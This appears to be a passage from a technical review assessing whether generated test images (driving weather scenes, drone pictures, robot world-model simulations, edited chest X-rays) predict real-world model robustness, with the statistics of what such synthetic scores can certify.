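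Using raw scores may thus explain most of the disagreement for averaged corruptions, but it explains hardly any of it for generated night scenes. There, the studies differ in how closely the synthetic shift matches the real one. Taori and colleagues had no real change of weather or lighting to compare with their synthetic ones, whereas Loiseau and colleagues compared generated night scenes with real ones. Loiseau and colleagues make a similar argument, accepting the criticism of simple augmentations but maintaining that newer generators are realistic enough for meaningful tests.

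The choice of models may also have raised the correlation. Transformers and ConvNeXt held up better than older networks in both real and generated weather. If that gap accounts for most of the correlation, generated night scenes could distinguish new designs from old ones but be of little use for choosing between two transformers. Computing the correlation within each group would show whether it does, much as it did for CLIP and ImageNet-D.

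### Whether real photographs are still needed

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real distribution shifts, so researchers don't need to photograph the real ones. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same Mannheim group, repeats the comparison and reaches the same conclusion. But both papers also report that synthetic fog and brightness are weak proxies, which makes the conclusion hard to accept without qualification.

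It took ACDC's real images to show that artificial snow predicts real performance but artificial fog does not. The corrupted images don't reveal this, since the snow looks no more convincing than the fog. Averaging over corruptions is safer than relying on one, but a correlation of 0.759 still means that nearly one in four pairs of models is ranked in the wrong order. A correlation also does not show whether a car's segmenter will reach 70 or 40 percent mIoU in fog.

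A rough test using the results of Loiseau and colleagues suggests that validating a synthetic method on one real dataset is not enough to justify using it for other conditions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of 0.85 on night, 0.86 on rain and 0.85 on snow, but only 0.77 on fog, which was no better than using no synthetic pictures at all. On India, the correlation was 0.71.

Loiseau and colleagues more cautiously propose generated scenes as a first step in validation, to weed out weak prototypes before the expensive tests on real data, though they can imagine generated tests replacing real ones some day. Weeding out is a good use, since it relies on large differences between models. They also generated flooded streets, roads covered in autumn leaves and burning buildings, and a strong model's predictions were visibly better than those of two weak ones. Synthetic tests would save the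 most effort in such rare conditions, but no real scores exist there to check them against.

### The BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested segmenters on real and synthetic driving scenes. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) report nearly 100 submissions in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. The real pictures came from ACDC and from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a set of road scenes with unexpected objects. The synthetic ones were Cityscapes photographs with added raindrops on the lens, lens flare, unknown objects, or random backgrounds in place of the road and pavement. The summary score combines mIoU with several measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the correlations below are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

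| | Real fog | Real night | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic raindrops | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic flare | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random road backgrounds | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Real rain | 0.92 | 0.73 | – | 0.97 |

Synthetic flare and random backgrounds predicted performance in real rain better than synthetic raindrops did. They don't resemble rain, so the agreement must reflect something more general, such as a model's overall quality or how sensible its confidence is. Night is again the exception, as performance at night correlated at only 0.73 with performance in real rain and 0.75 with performance on synthetic flare. A team that needs to rank models for night driving would have to test them on night scenes.

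A few weak entries may also explain much of the high correlation in this challenge. The winning team published scores for seven versions of its system. A new calculation across these versions gives a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between scores on raindrops and scores on ACDC. The rank correlation is only 0.75, and among the five best versions it is 0.30. Those five are within 2.5 points of each other on ACDC and within one point on raindrops. The synthetic raindrop test clearly separated the two poor versions from the rest, but it was little help in ranking the other five.

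### Confidence and unknown objects

Loiseau and colleagues also used their generated scenes to correct models' confidence. Before a network turns its raw outputs z into probabilities, one can divide them by a number T, called the temperature:

p = softmax(z / T)

A T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its answers. The aim is to reduce the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Are We on the Right Track?*, found that this technique brought only marginal gains on ACDC and IDD.

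Fitting the temperatures on generated scenes of the matching condition reduced the error on real photographs for all 40 models in rain, 38 in snow, 37 in fog, 36 at night and 29 in India. The improvement was smaller than from fitting on real photographs of the same condition, but clearly larger than from fitting on ordinary Cityscapes pictures.

The weather in the pictures may hardly matter, though. When Loiseau and colleagues fitted the temperatures on a mixture of 28 places, seasons and kinds of weather suggested by ChatGPT, the results were about as good. Leaving rain out of the mixture made no difference to the success rate in real rain. Models are overconfident on most unfamiliar pictures, so any varied set may be enough to correct them. Calibration therefore depends less than ranking on how closely the synthetic pictures match real conditions, and better calibration is only weak evidence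 that the generated rain resembles real rain.

Their other experiment tested driving models on objects outside the classes they were trained to label. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to paint one of 42 objects, such as an armchair, a penguin or a bathtub, into a random box in a Cityscapes photograph. They made 23,040 pictures and selected 656 that looked realistic. A segmentation model should be less certain about the pixels of an unknown object, so they compared the models' uncertainty on the painted objects with that on real ones from SegmentMeIfYouCan.

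Average uncertainty on the unknown objects correlated at 0.94 between synthetic and real pictures. Measures of how well the uncertainty separates the objects from the rest of the scene correlated at around 0.8 for the hand-picked pictures and somewhat less for the full set. In the BRAVO challenge, which used the same 656 pictures, the correlation was 0.69. It may be lower because BRAVO's synthetic score also counts how well a model segments the rest of the street, while its score on the real set doesn't.

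To check whether odd edges or textures in the painted objects had made the models uncertain, Loiseau and colleagues painted cars into the scenes by the same method. The models responded to these cars much as they did to real ones, so the uncertainty about penguins and bathtubs must come mainly from the objects themselves. Other makers of synthetic tests could easily copy this control.

### Detectors and drones

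For object detection, where a model draws a box around each object, there is less evidence from real photographs. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests 61 detectors, but only on synthetic corruptions. Detectors' scores on flat pixel corruptions correlate strongly with their scores on newer synthetic corruptions that take depth into account. Their scores on clean pictures also predict their corruption scores well, which again suggests that much of the agreement between tests comes from general competence.

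In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) directly compared how models rank on synthetic and real drone pictures. They tested the detection of road debris, using an image generator to add debris to real drone footage and having people draw the bounding boxes by hand. Four vision-language systems scored lower on the 200 synthetic pictures than on 76 real ones, but they ranked in the same order on both. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so this evidence is encouraging but limited.

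In a second test, four traffic detectors scored higher on the synthetic pictures than on the real ones. A different detector came first on each set, and three of the six pairs of detectors switched order, the number expected from a random ranking. Zhi and colleagues also found that the synthetic collection contained too few small objects, which are usually the hardest to detect from the air.

The second result may reflect the difference in scenes rather than a fault in the generator. The detectors were trained on VisDrone, which also supplied the real test photographs, while the synthetic pictures showed scenes such as illegal fishing and water rescue. The ranking might also have changed on real photographs of those scenes. In the debris test, by contrast, the synthetic pictures were made from real drone frames of city roads, and both sets had almost the same average number of objects per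 picture.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real bad-weather photographs. This partly solves a problem with CNS-Bench, where the strength of the generated snow was unmeasured. The adjustment is a sensible precaution, but according to CrowdCC's documentation, it does not check whether models rank the same way in real weather, so a comparison of rankings is still needed.

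## Robot trials and hospital scans: generated tests against systems in use

A robot acts on what it sees, so its mistakes change what it sees next. If it reaches too far left, it may knock over the cup it was meant to pick up and then have to pick up a cup lying on its side. A generated test for robots therefore has to predict how the scene changes after every movement. The program under test, called a policy, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its usual score is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the task.

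Robotics researchers check generated tests against laboratory trials, and medical researchers check them against archived hospital scans. Both the trials and the scans are closer to deployment than ImageNet is, but neither comes from a deployed system.

### Editing the robot's workspace

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind tested policies for a two-armed robot inside a video generator. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The model receives the views from four cameras and the policy's proposed movements, and generates the frames that should follow. The policy then chooses its next movements based on those frames. A generator used this way is called a world model. Each attempt lasts eight seconds, and people watch the video to judge whether it succeeded.

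To create a shift, the team gives an image editor the first frame from the overhead camera and a description of the change. Another version of Veo 2 draws matching views for the other three cameras. The team made four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth as a new background
- a small unfamiliar soft toy as a distractor
- a large soft toy as a distractor
- a new object to handle, such as a pink brush instead of a banana

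The cloth is the closest to the attribute shifts in earlier benchmarks, while a new object changes the task itself.

The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real cloths, toys and other objects and ran the policies on real robots. Including the trials in ordinary scenes, they made more than 1,600 real attempts. They tested eight versions of the policy in the ordinary scenes, which covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and five versions in the edited scenes.

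### Levels, rankings and the order of the shifts

Predicted success was lower than real success in both ordinary and edited scenes. This may be partly because Veo has trouble rendering contact between the gripper and small objects. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

The rankings held up better. Besides Pearson correlation, the team reports the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the real success rates of policies i and j, the violation V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| when the simulator puts the two in the wrong order and 0 when it doesn't. Then

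MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

The measure averages each policy's worst ranking violation, so a score of 0 means a perfect ranking. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 80 and 40 percent raises the score much more than swapping two with rates of 80 and 78 percent.

For its strongest policy, the team used the same measures to compare the four kinds of shift. Veo predicted that distractors would do the least harm, the cloth more, and new objects the most. Results in the real trials largely matched this order, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. But if the correlation covers only four points, unrelated scores would reach 0.86 about one time in 14. The MMRV is also above zero, which means the predicted order was not perfect. If the simulator swapped just one pair of shifts, their real success rates differed by 12 points.

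When the team compared policies under the same shift, predicted and real success correlated strongly for the cloth and the distractors. With new objects, every policy did badly, so the policies were hard to rank.

The real trials also measure performance imprecisely. If each of the eight policies attempted each ordinary combination once, that took 640 trials and left about 50 for each policy under each shift. A success rate of 50 percent measured in 50 trials is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the real trials could easily put two similar policies in the wrong order.

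An earlier study, *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), had already used edited images to find changes that would harm a policy. It relied on anomaly detection, whereas Veo simulates the whole attempt and can show how the policy fails. For example, when told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for the more familiar banana.

The Gemini Robotics Team also edited hazards into scenes. The policy touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and left a pair of scissors inside a laptop when told to close it. Both failures recurred with real props. These two examples don't show how often such predictions hold, because the team doesn't say how many predicted failures did not recur. That number matters because Wiles and colleagues could not confirm some predicted failures on photographs.

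### SIMPLER

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced the MMRV and SIMPLER, a set of test environments in an ordinary physics simulator. They replayed recorded commands on a simulated arm and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until it followed the real arm's path. To match the real scene's appearance, they put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and projected textures from photographs onto the 3D models.

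Here are their results for picking up a Coke can.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The simulator ranked the top three policies in reverse order. Because their real success rates are within seven points of each other, the MMRV is only 0.031 and the Pearson correlation is 0.976. Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps, is 0.77. The test would reliably rule out the two weak policies, but a team using it to choose among the best three would have picked the worst of them. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by 13 points on average.

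Matching only part of the scene could make the ranking worse. On tasks with a cabinet drawer, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching and 0.050 with full matching, but 0.142 with a real background and a matched cabinet but an unmatched robot arm. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of a picture disturb the policies, much as cut edges may disturb a classifier. They compared only three policies here, so the exact figures matter less than the possibility that partial matching does harm.

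They also changed one property at a time, measured the effects on two versions of RT-1, and compared them with real results from an earlier study of tabletop tasks. The table gives the size of the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Shift | RT-1, simulated | RT-1, real | RT-1 with augmentation, simulated | RT-1 with augmentation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
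| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

The simulator ranked all five shifts correctly by effect size for the ordinary RT-1, and swapped only lighting and distractors for the other model. Most of the simulated effects were within five points of the real ones. The exception was table texture for the ordinary RT-1, where the simulated effect was little more than a third of the real one.

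The simulated figures also average the sizes of the changes regardless of direction. In the underlying success rates, new backgrounds and lighting raised the ordinary RT-1's simulated success by about 4 and 6 points. If they lowered success on the real robot, the simulator got the size of these small effects about right but the direction wrong.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues checked a simulated result on a real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base had failed every attempt when the arm had its original, unmatched colours, while RT-1-X had been much less sensitive to them. When they wrapped a real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3 percent to zero and RT-1-X's from 76 to 52 percent. The simulation had correctly predicted which policy would stop working, although both lost a similar number of percentage points.

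### Newer robot results

*REALM* (2025) tested simulated shifts on a larger scale, with three policies, seven tasks, five kinds of perturbation and nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real attempts. It scored progress through each task rather than success alone. Simulated and real progress correlated strongly under each perturbation, and the fitted line was close to y = x, so in this case the simulated scores seem to have matched the real ones in level as well.

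Many of the 2026 studies compare policies without deliberately changing an attribute, and some make the prediction easier. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies on the same 90 real sessions. But its world model received each policy's sequence of movements and only had to predict the outcome. If a new tablecloth had caused a policy to make a mistake, that mistake would already have been in the sequence. The result is good evidence that the model can predict the outcomes of recorded attempts, but not that it can predict how a policy will act in a scene that hasn't been built. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), like Veo, uses the harder arrangement, in which the policy responds to generated frames.

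Simulated success rates can be too low or too high. *GSWorld* (2025), a photorealistic simulator, underestimated real success for both of its policies on all four tasks, by 6 to 20 points. The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks look easier than they were. This can happen when a model generates a completed grasp for an attempt that failed, as the baseline world models did in *DreamTrue* (2026), though the reference in that paper was another simulator rather than a real robot. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated success rate by adding a standard number of points.

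Agreement also depends on the task, so a high correlation on one task is weak evidence of a high correlation on another. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general handling tasks but 0.84 once tasks that need precision were included. The policy could make up for the simulator's flaws by trying again on the general tasks, but a failed first attempt was harder to recover from on the precision tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real picking-up tasks, and less certain correlations for opening and closing things. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the most accurate world model for sweeping up trash was not the most accurate for collecting clothes.

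Some of the real samples are very small. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 based on 20 real trials per policy, and *Persistent Robot World Models* used five per policy and task. None of these studies compares a simulated score with the performance of a robot deployed in a home or warehouse.

### Editing chest X-rays

Doctors treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Most archived X-rays that show a drain also show a pneumothorax, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain. It will then wrongly flag patients who have recovered but still have the drain.

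Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (*RadEdit*, 2023) made X-rays of this kind by editing existing ones with a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. The user marks the area to edit, here the pneumothorax, with one mask and the area to keep, here the drain, with another. As in ImageNet-E, the diffusion model redraws the picture from a noisy copy. At each step, a prompt describing a normal scan guides the changes to the edited area, and the method restores the original in the protected area. The model can also slightly adjust the rest of the picture to avoid a visible border.

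RadEdit imitates three kinds of shift. In an acquisition shift, the scans come from different equipment or hospitals. The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive scans from one source and negative scans from another, then removed the signs of disease from the positive scans, which produced negative scans that still had the markings of the positive source. The drain without a pneumothorax is a manifestation shift, in which the disease appears with different visible features. For a population shift, the researchers added fluid, pacemakers or patches of opaque lung tissue to healthy scans and tested models that outline the lungs.

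| Classifier | Accuracy on unedited scans | Accuracy on edited scans |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, standard training | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The classifiers with better training serve as a control. They lose little or no accuracy on the edited scans, so traces of editing probably don't explain why the other two collapse. However, the edited sets contain only negative scans, which makes the control less convincing, since a classifier that always predicted "no disease" would score 100 percent on them.

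The experiments do not compare the edited scans with real scans that have the same shift. The pneumothorax test set includes 16 real scans with a drain and no pneumothorax, but the results table gives no accuracy for them. They are too few for a precise figure but would have been a useful check. The standard classifier should get about three right at 17.9 percent accuracy and about 15 at 93.3 percent. An earlier study of real scans, whose design Pérez-García and colleagues followed, found that classifiers do significantly worse on such patients. This supports the direction of the result but not its size. The RadEdit paper cautions that a drop on edited scans may not indicate real-world performance, because the edits may be poor.

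### Artifacts in earlier editing methods

Poor edits were a serious problem in the methods that Pérez-García and colleagues tried first. LANCE, which had worked well on ordinary photographs, edits the whole image without a mask. On X-rays, it removed the drain along with the pneumothorax, and this confounding shift would have hidden the weakness being tested. It also lowered the contrast and altered the letters that mark the left and right sides.

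The researchers measured the effect on lung outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two areas divided by their combined size. A well-trained model scored 95.5 on unedited scans, 93.9 on scans where RadEdit had added fluid to the lungs, and 78.9 on scans where LANCE had done the same. LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs, so the original outlines no longer fitted. A developer using LANCE would have blamed the fluid for a drop of nearly 17 points, of which about 15 probably came from LANCE's editing.

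Another method, DiffEdit, chooses the area to edit automatically. The areas it chose overlapped poorly with the hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax (a Dice score of 18.4 with settings tuned on separate scans) and often included the drain. Even when given hand-drawn masks, it could leave sharp edges.

### Generated scanners against real ones

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared classifier performance on generated and real scans, a comparison that RadEdit lacks. Their generator encodes a patient's scan, changes a recorded attribute such as the scanner type or the patient's sex, and decodes the result, which is meant to keep the anatomy the same. They trained classifiers on scans from one group, such as one manufacturer's scanners, and tested them on generated and real scans from the other group. They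 matched the real groups on disease prevalence and, for the X-rays, on age.

The study compares changes in performance, not raw scores. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, it uses average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks scans with the disease above those without it. The table also gives Kendall's τ, the number of pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

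| Shift | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ | Best Pearson correlation for a simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 |
| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Scanner, mammography | 0.69 | 0.53 | weaker than 0.69 |

Generated scans were clearly better predictors than the simple perturbations, such as changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness. But the correlation of 0.93 overstates how well they rank classifiers. It pools nine classifiers tested on one scanner type, where performance fell, with nine tested on the other, where it rose. Of the 153 possible pairs, 81 contain one classifier from each group. If every classifier in the first group lost performance and every one in the second gained, in both tests, then the two tests order all 81 of these pairs the same way. In that case, a τ of 0.49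 means they agree on 33 of the other 72 pairs and disagree on 39, so the generated scans would have ranked classifiers facing the same scanner no better than chance.

The same calculation gives better results for the other X-ray shifts. Even if every pair from different groups agreed, τ within the groups would have to be at least 0.36 for sex and about 0.26 for both changes together. The generated scans therefore helped somewhat in choosing between classifiers in these cases.

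For mammography, where the task was to classify breast density, the generated scans correctly predicted the direction of the change in performance in 96 percent of cases but underestimated its size. On the scanner with the largest gap, their average error was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple perturbations barely lowered performance, yet their errors were only slightly larger, at 0.033 to 0.040, so the generated scans seem to have captured only a small part of the real drop. The edits may have been too weak. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), which used the same two datasets, generated scanner changes fooled a scanner classifier 94 percent of the time on chest X-rays but only 77 percent on mammograms.

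The real scans in the study by Stammel and colleagues came from the same two collections as the training data, not from a new hospital. The generator had also learned from scans made on the target scanners, though without their diagnoses. A hospital could therefore use the method only after a new machine had produced many unlabelled scans.

### A second hospital

A change of hospital involves more than a change of scanner. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) set a detector of generated X-rays so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the genuine scans in one collection. The detector then flagged 59 percent of the genuine scans in another collection. A test that alters one named attribute could easily miss whatever differences between the collections caused this increase.

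*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several kinds of network on each of several collections and tested them on the others. Performance was consistently worse on the outside collections, and the size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the network. A correct ranking of networks may therefore be less useful to a hospital than a good estimate of the drop at its own site. The mammography result is discouraging about the prospect of getting such an estimate. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24 percent of their specificity at outside sites, which means more false alarms, and calls local testing essential before clinical use.

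The data for a better check already exist. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) evaluated classifiers on four outside collections of chest X-rays, but used its generated scans for training rather than testing. Researchers could edit scans to resemble each of those collections, use them to predict the drop in performance, and compare the prediction with the real drop.

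Even that would use archived scans, and none of these medical studies compares a generated test with a classifier's record in routine care. A hospital could make that comparison by running the stress test before it installs a classifier, recording the predicted drop in performance, and checking the prediction against several months of confirmed diagnoses.

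## What a synthetic score can certify

A developer whose classifier scores 70 percent on generated snow scenes might use that score to support any of four claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. All four need some real data, and the amount needed grows quickly with the strength of the claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model fails on this kind of image | Real photographs of that kind on which it fails, and similar ones without the attribute on which it doesn't |
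| Model A is more robust than model B to this shift | Agreement between synthetic and real scores among models with similar in-distribution accuracy, and a large enough gap between A and B |
| A new model's real accuracy lies in this range | Synthetic and real scores for many similar models under the same shift |
| This system is safe to deploy under this shift | How often the whole system fails in real conditions, how much harm its failures do, and monitoring after release |

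### What the confidence interval covers

Test results often come with a 95 percent confidence interval. For an accuracy of p measured on n pictures, it is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

For a model with 70 percent accuracy on 10,000 synthetic images, the 95 percent confidence interval is plus or minus 0.9 points. With a million images, it would be plus or minus 0.09 points. The interval is calculated only from the accuracy and the number of images, so it does not account for how realistically the generator renders snow.

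The total error has two parts:

measured synthetic − true real = (measured synthetic − true synthetic) + (true synthetic − true real)

"True synthetic" accuracy is the score the classifier would get on unlimited pictures from the same generator and prompts. The confidence interval covers only the difference between that score and the measured one. Generating more pictures does not reduce the difference between true synthetic and true real accuracy, which can be far larger. In the CNS-Bench comparison, a ResNet-50 scored about 95 percent on mild generated weather and 68 percent on photographs of real weather, so an interval of less than a point around the first score would still have been about 26 points above the second.

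The interval is often too narrow even as a measure of sampling error, because the formula assumes independent pictures. Generated pictures usually come in groups that share a prompt, a learned word or a starting noise pattern. If each group has m pictures and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as the formula assumes. For example, if the 10,000 pictures come from 100 prompts with 100 pictures each, and ρ is 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as large and the interval is plus or minus 3.0 points instead of 0.9. The developer would learn more from new prompts than from more pictures per prompt.

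The distance measures that Guillory and colleagues calibrated on synthetic shifts, including the Fréchet distance, did not reliably predict accuracy drops on real shifts. There is therefore no standard way to convert the distance between generated and real pictures into points of accuracy and widen the interval by that amount.

### One failure, or one pair of models

A generated picture that fools a classifier proves only that the classifier fails on that picture. The empty plates showed why a claim about photographs needs photographs, but a severe failure doesn't need many. Suppose a classifier gets 20 percent on generated mugs in snow. The developer photographs 20 different mugs in snow, and the classifier recognises four. The exact 95 percent interval for its real accuracy runs from 6 to 44 percent, so it probably fails on most such mugs. If it recognises 16 of another 20 mugs photographed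 in clear weather, chance would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times. (All these figures are invented.)

The opposite claim, that the classifier works in snow, is much harder to support. A good score on generated snow makes failures unlikely only on the kinds of snow the generator produces. If the generator never produces half-buried mugs, failures on them won't show up in the test.

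For a comparison of two models, the size of the gap between them matters as much as the correlation. The earlier formula gave the chance that two tests agree on a pair of models picked at random. A developer who has already run the synthetic test knows more than that. Assume again that synthetic and real scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, and that A leads B on the synthetic test by d standard deviations of the synthetic scores. The probability that A also has the higher real score is

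Φ( r·d / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| A's lead on the synthetic test | r = 0.85 | r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 72% | 54% |
| 1 standard deviation | 87% | 58% |
| 2 standard deviations | 99% | 65% |

If synthetic scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across models and r = 0.85, model A must lead by about 11.5 points on the synthetic test for us to be 95 percent sure that it is better under real shift. At r = 0.27, it must lead by about 66 points, and hardly any two models would differ that much.

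Claiming that one model is more *robust* than another, rather than just more accurate, requires a correlation between synthetic and real-shift accuracy that controls for in-distribution accuracy. That correlation was only about 0.24 for averaged corruptions and ImageNetV2, so even a large lead on the corruptions is weak evidence of greater robustness. For generated night scenes it was at least 0.81, which can support much stronger claims.

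### Predicting a new model's accuracy

A developer who has synthetic and real scores for a set of models can fit a line and use it to predict the real score of a new model from its synthetic one. With x for synthetic scores, y for real ones and σ for their standard deviations, the prediction is

ŷ = ȳ + r · (σ_y/σ_x) · (x − x̄)

The fit corrects for a synthetic test that is always 30 points too hard, because it uses only the new model's distance from the average synthetic score. If the synthetic and real scores have the same spread, the fit multiplies that distance by r. A model 10 points above average on the synthetic test should then be 8.5 points above average on real photographs at r = 0.85, but only 2.7 points above at r = 0.27.

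If the errors around the line are normal, and we ignore uncertainty in the line itself, the 95 percent range for the new model is

ŷ ± 1.96 · σ_y · √(1 − r²)

The table assumes that real scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 8 points.

| Correlation | Range around the prediction |
|---|---|
| No synthetic test | ±15.7 points |
| 0.27 | ±15.1 points |
| 0.85 | ±8.3 points |
| 0.95 | ±4.9 points |
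| 0.98 | ±3.1 points |

A strong correlation is much less useful for predicting a model's accuracy than for ranking models. At r = 0.27, the synthetic test narrows the range of likely accuracy under real shift by only about half a percentage point. At r = 0.85, it nearly halves the range, but a developer who predicts 62 percent still has to allow for about 54 to 70 percent. That range may be too wide to decide whether the model is good enough.

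These ranges are also optimistic, because the developer has to estimate the line from a limited number of models. If n is the number of models and s the estimated scatter around the line, the full range is

ŷ ± t · s · √( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/((n − 1)σ_x²) )

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and is slightly above 2 for large samples. With 40 models and r = 0.85, the range for an average model grows from 8.3 to 8.6 points either way. With ten models it grows to 10.2 points, and to 12.1 for a model two standard deviations above the average. New models are often better than all the models in the fit, which is where the line is least certain.

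The correlation is uncertain too. In the driving study it is 0.85, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.92. The range would be about 11 points either way at a correlation of 0.73, and about 6 at 0.92.

None of these formulas accounts for a new model that differs in kind from the fitted ones. The scatter around the line describes how much the fitted models differed from one another, so it applies to a new model only if that model effectively comes from the same population. A network trained on pictures from the test's own generator does not. In the ImageNet-D paper, such a network gained 19 points on the synthetic test but less than five on ObjectNet, so a line fitted to ordinary networks would probably have overestimated its accuracy on real images. CLIP models may also depart from a line fitted to networks trained on ImageNet.

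The line also applies to only one shift. Fog has its own slope, offset and scatter, so a developer can't use the values for snow. To claim that the method works for unmeasured shifts, the developer would need a sample of shifts, and testing 40 models on five shifts gives a sample size of only five for that claim.

A simple check is to leave out a whole family of models, fit the line to the rest and see how many of the excluded models fall within their predicted ranges. The same can be done with a whole shift. Leaving out one model at a time is a weaker check if close relatives of that model remain in the fit.

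### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Real snow photographs may be easy to collect but expensive to label. A vision-language model could label them cheaply, but its mistakes would bias the measured accuracy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* how to get valid confidence intervals by combining many machine predictions with a small human-labelled sample, without assuming anything about the model making the predictions. More accurate predictions give narrower intervals. They demonstrated the method on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology.

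Suppose a developer wants a classifier's accuracy in snow and has L photographs with human labels and U others without. Let Z be 1 if the classifier is right according to a person and 0 if it's wrong. Let g be the same judgement according to the labelling model. A version of the estimate in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is

estimate = λ · (average of g over the U photographs) + (average of Z − λ·g over the L photographs)

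The second term corrects the first, and *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls this correction a rectifier. The number λ sets how much weight the machine labels get. At 0, the estimate is the average of the human judgements. With a suitable λ, the estimate's variance is no larger than the variance of that average.

In a hypothetical case with λ = 1, the labelling model's labels put the classifier's accuracy at 78 percent on 10,000 photographs without human labels. On 300 other photographs, the classifier's accuracy is 69 percent by human labels and 76 percent by the model's labels. The model's labels overestimate accuracy by seven points on those 300, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 7, or 71 percent.

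If the two kinds of label lead to different judgements on 27 of the 300 photographs, the interval around the estimate is plus or minus 3.4 points. With the 300 human labels alone, it would be plus or minus 5.2 points. The developer would need about 700 human labels to narrow it to 3.4, so the machine labels save about 400 human labels.

The correction works because the machine's average error cancels. Over many repetitions, the first term averages to λ times the machine-judged accuracy on the unlabelled photographs, and the second averages to the true accuracy minus λ times the machine-judged accuracy on the labelled ones. If both sets are random samples of the target photographs, the two machine-judged accuracies are equal on average, so the two terms add up to the true accuracy.

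Generated pictures break this cancellation. If the developer replaces the 10,000 unlabelled photographs with generated snow scenes, the estimate is wrong by

λ · (machine-judged accuracy on generated pictures − machine-judged accuracy on real ones)

The confidence interval doesn't account for this gap between synthetic and real inputs either. In the invented example, if the labelling model marks the classifier correct on 90 percent of the generated scenes, the estimate becomes 83 percent instead of 71. The interval is still only 3.4 points either way, so the error would be easy to overlook. The guarantee requires real inputs from the target distribution, which an image generator can't supply.

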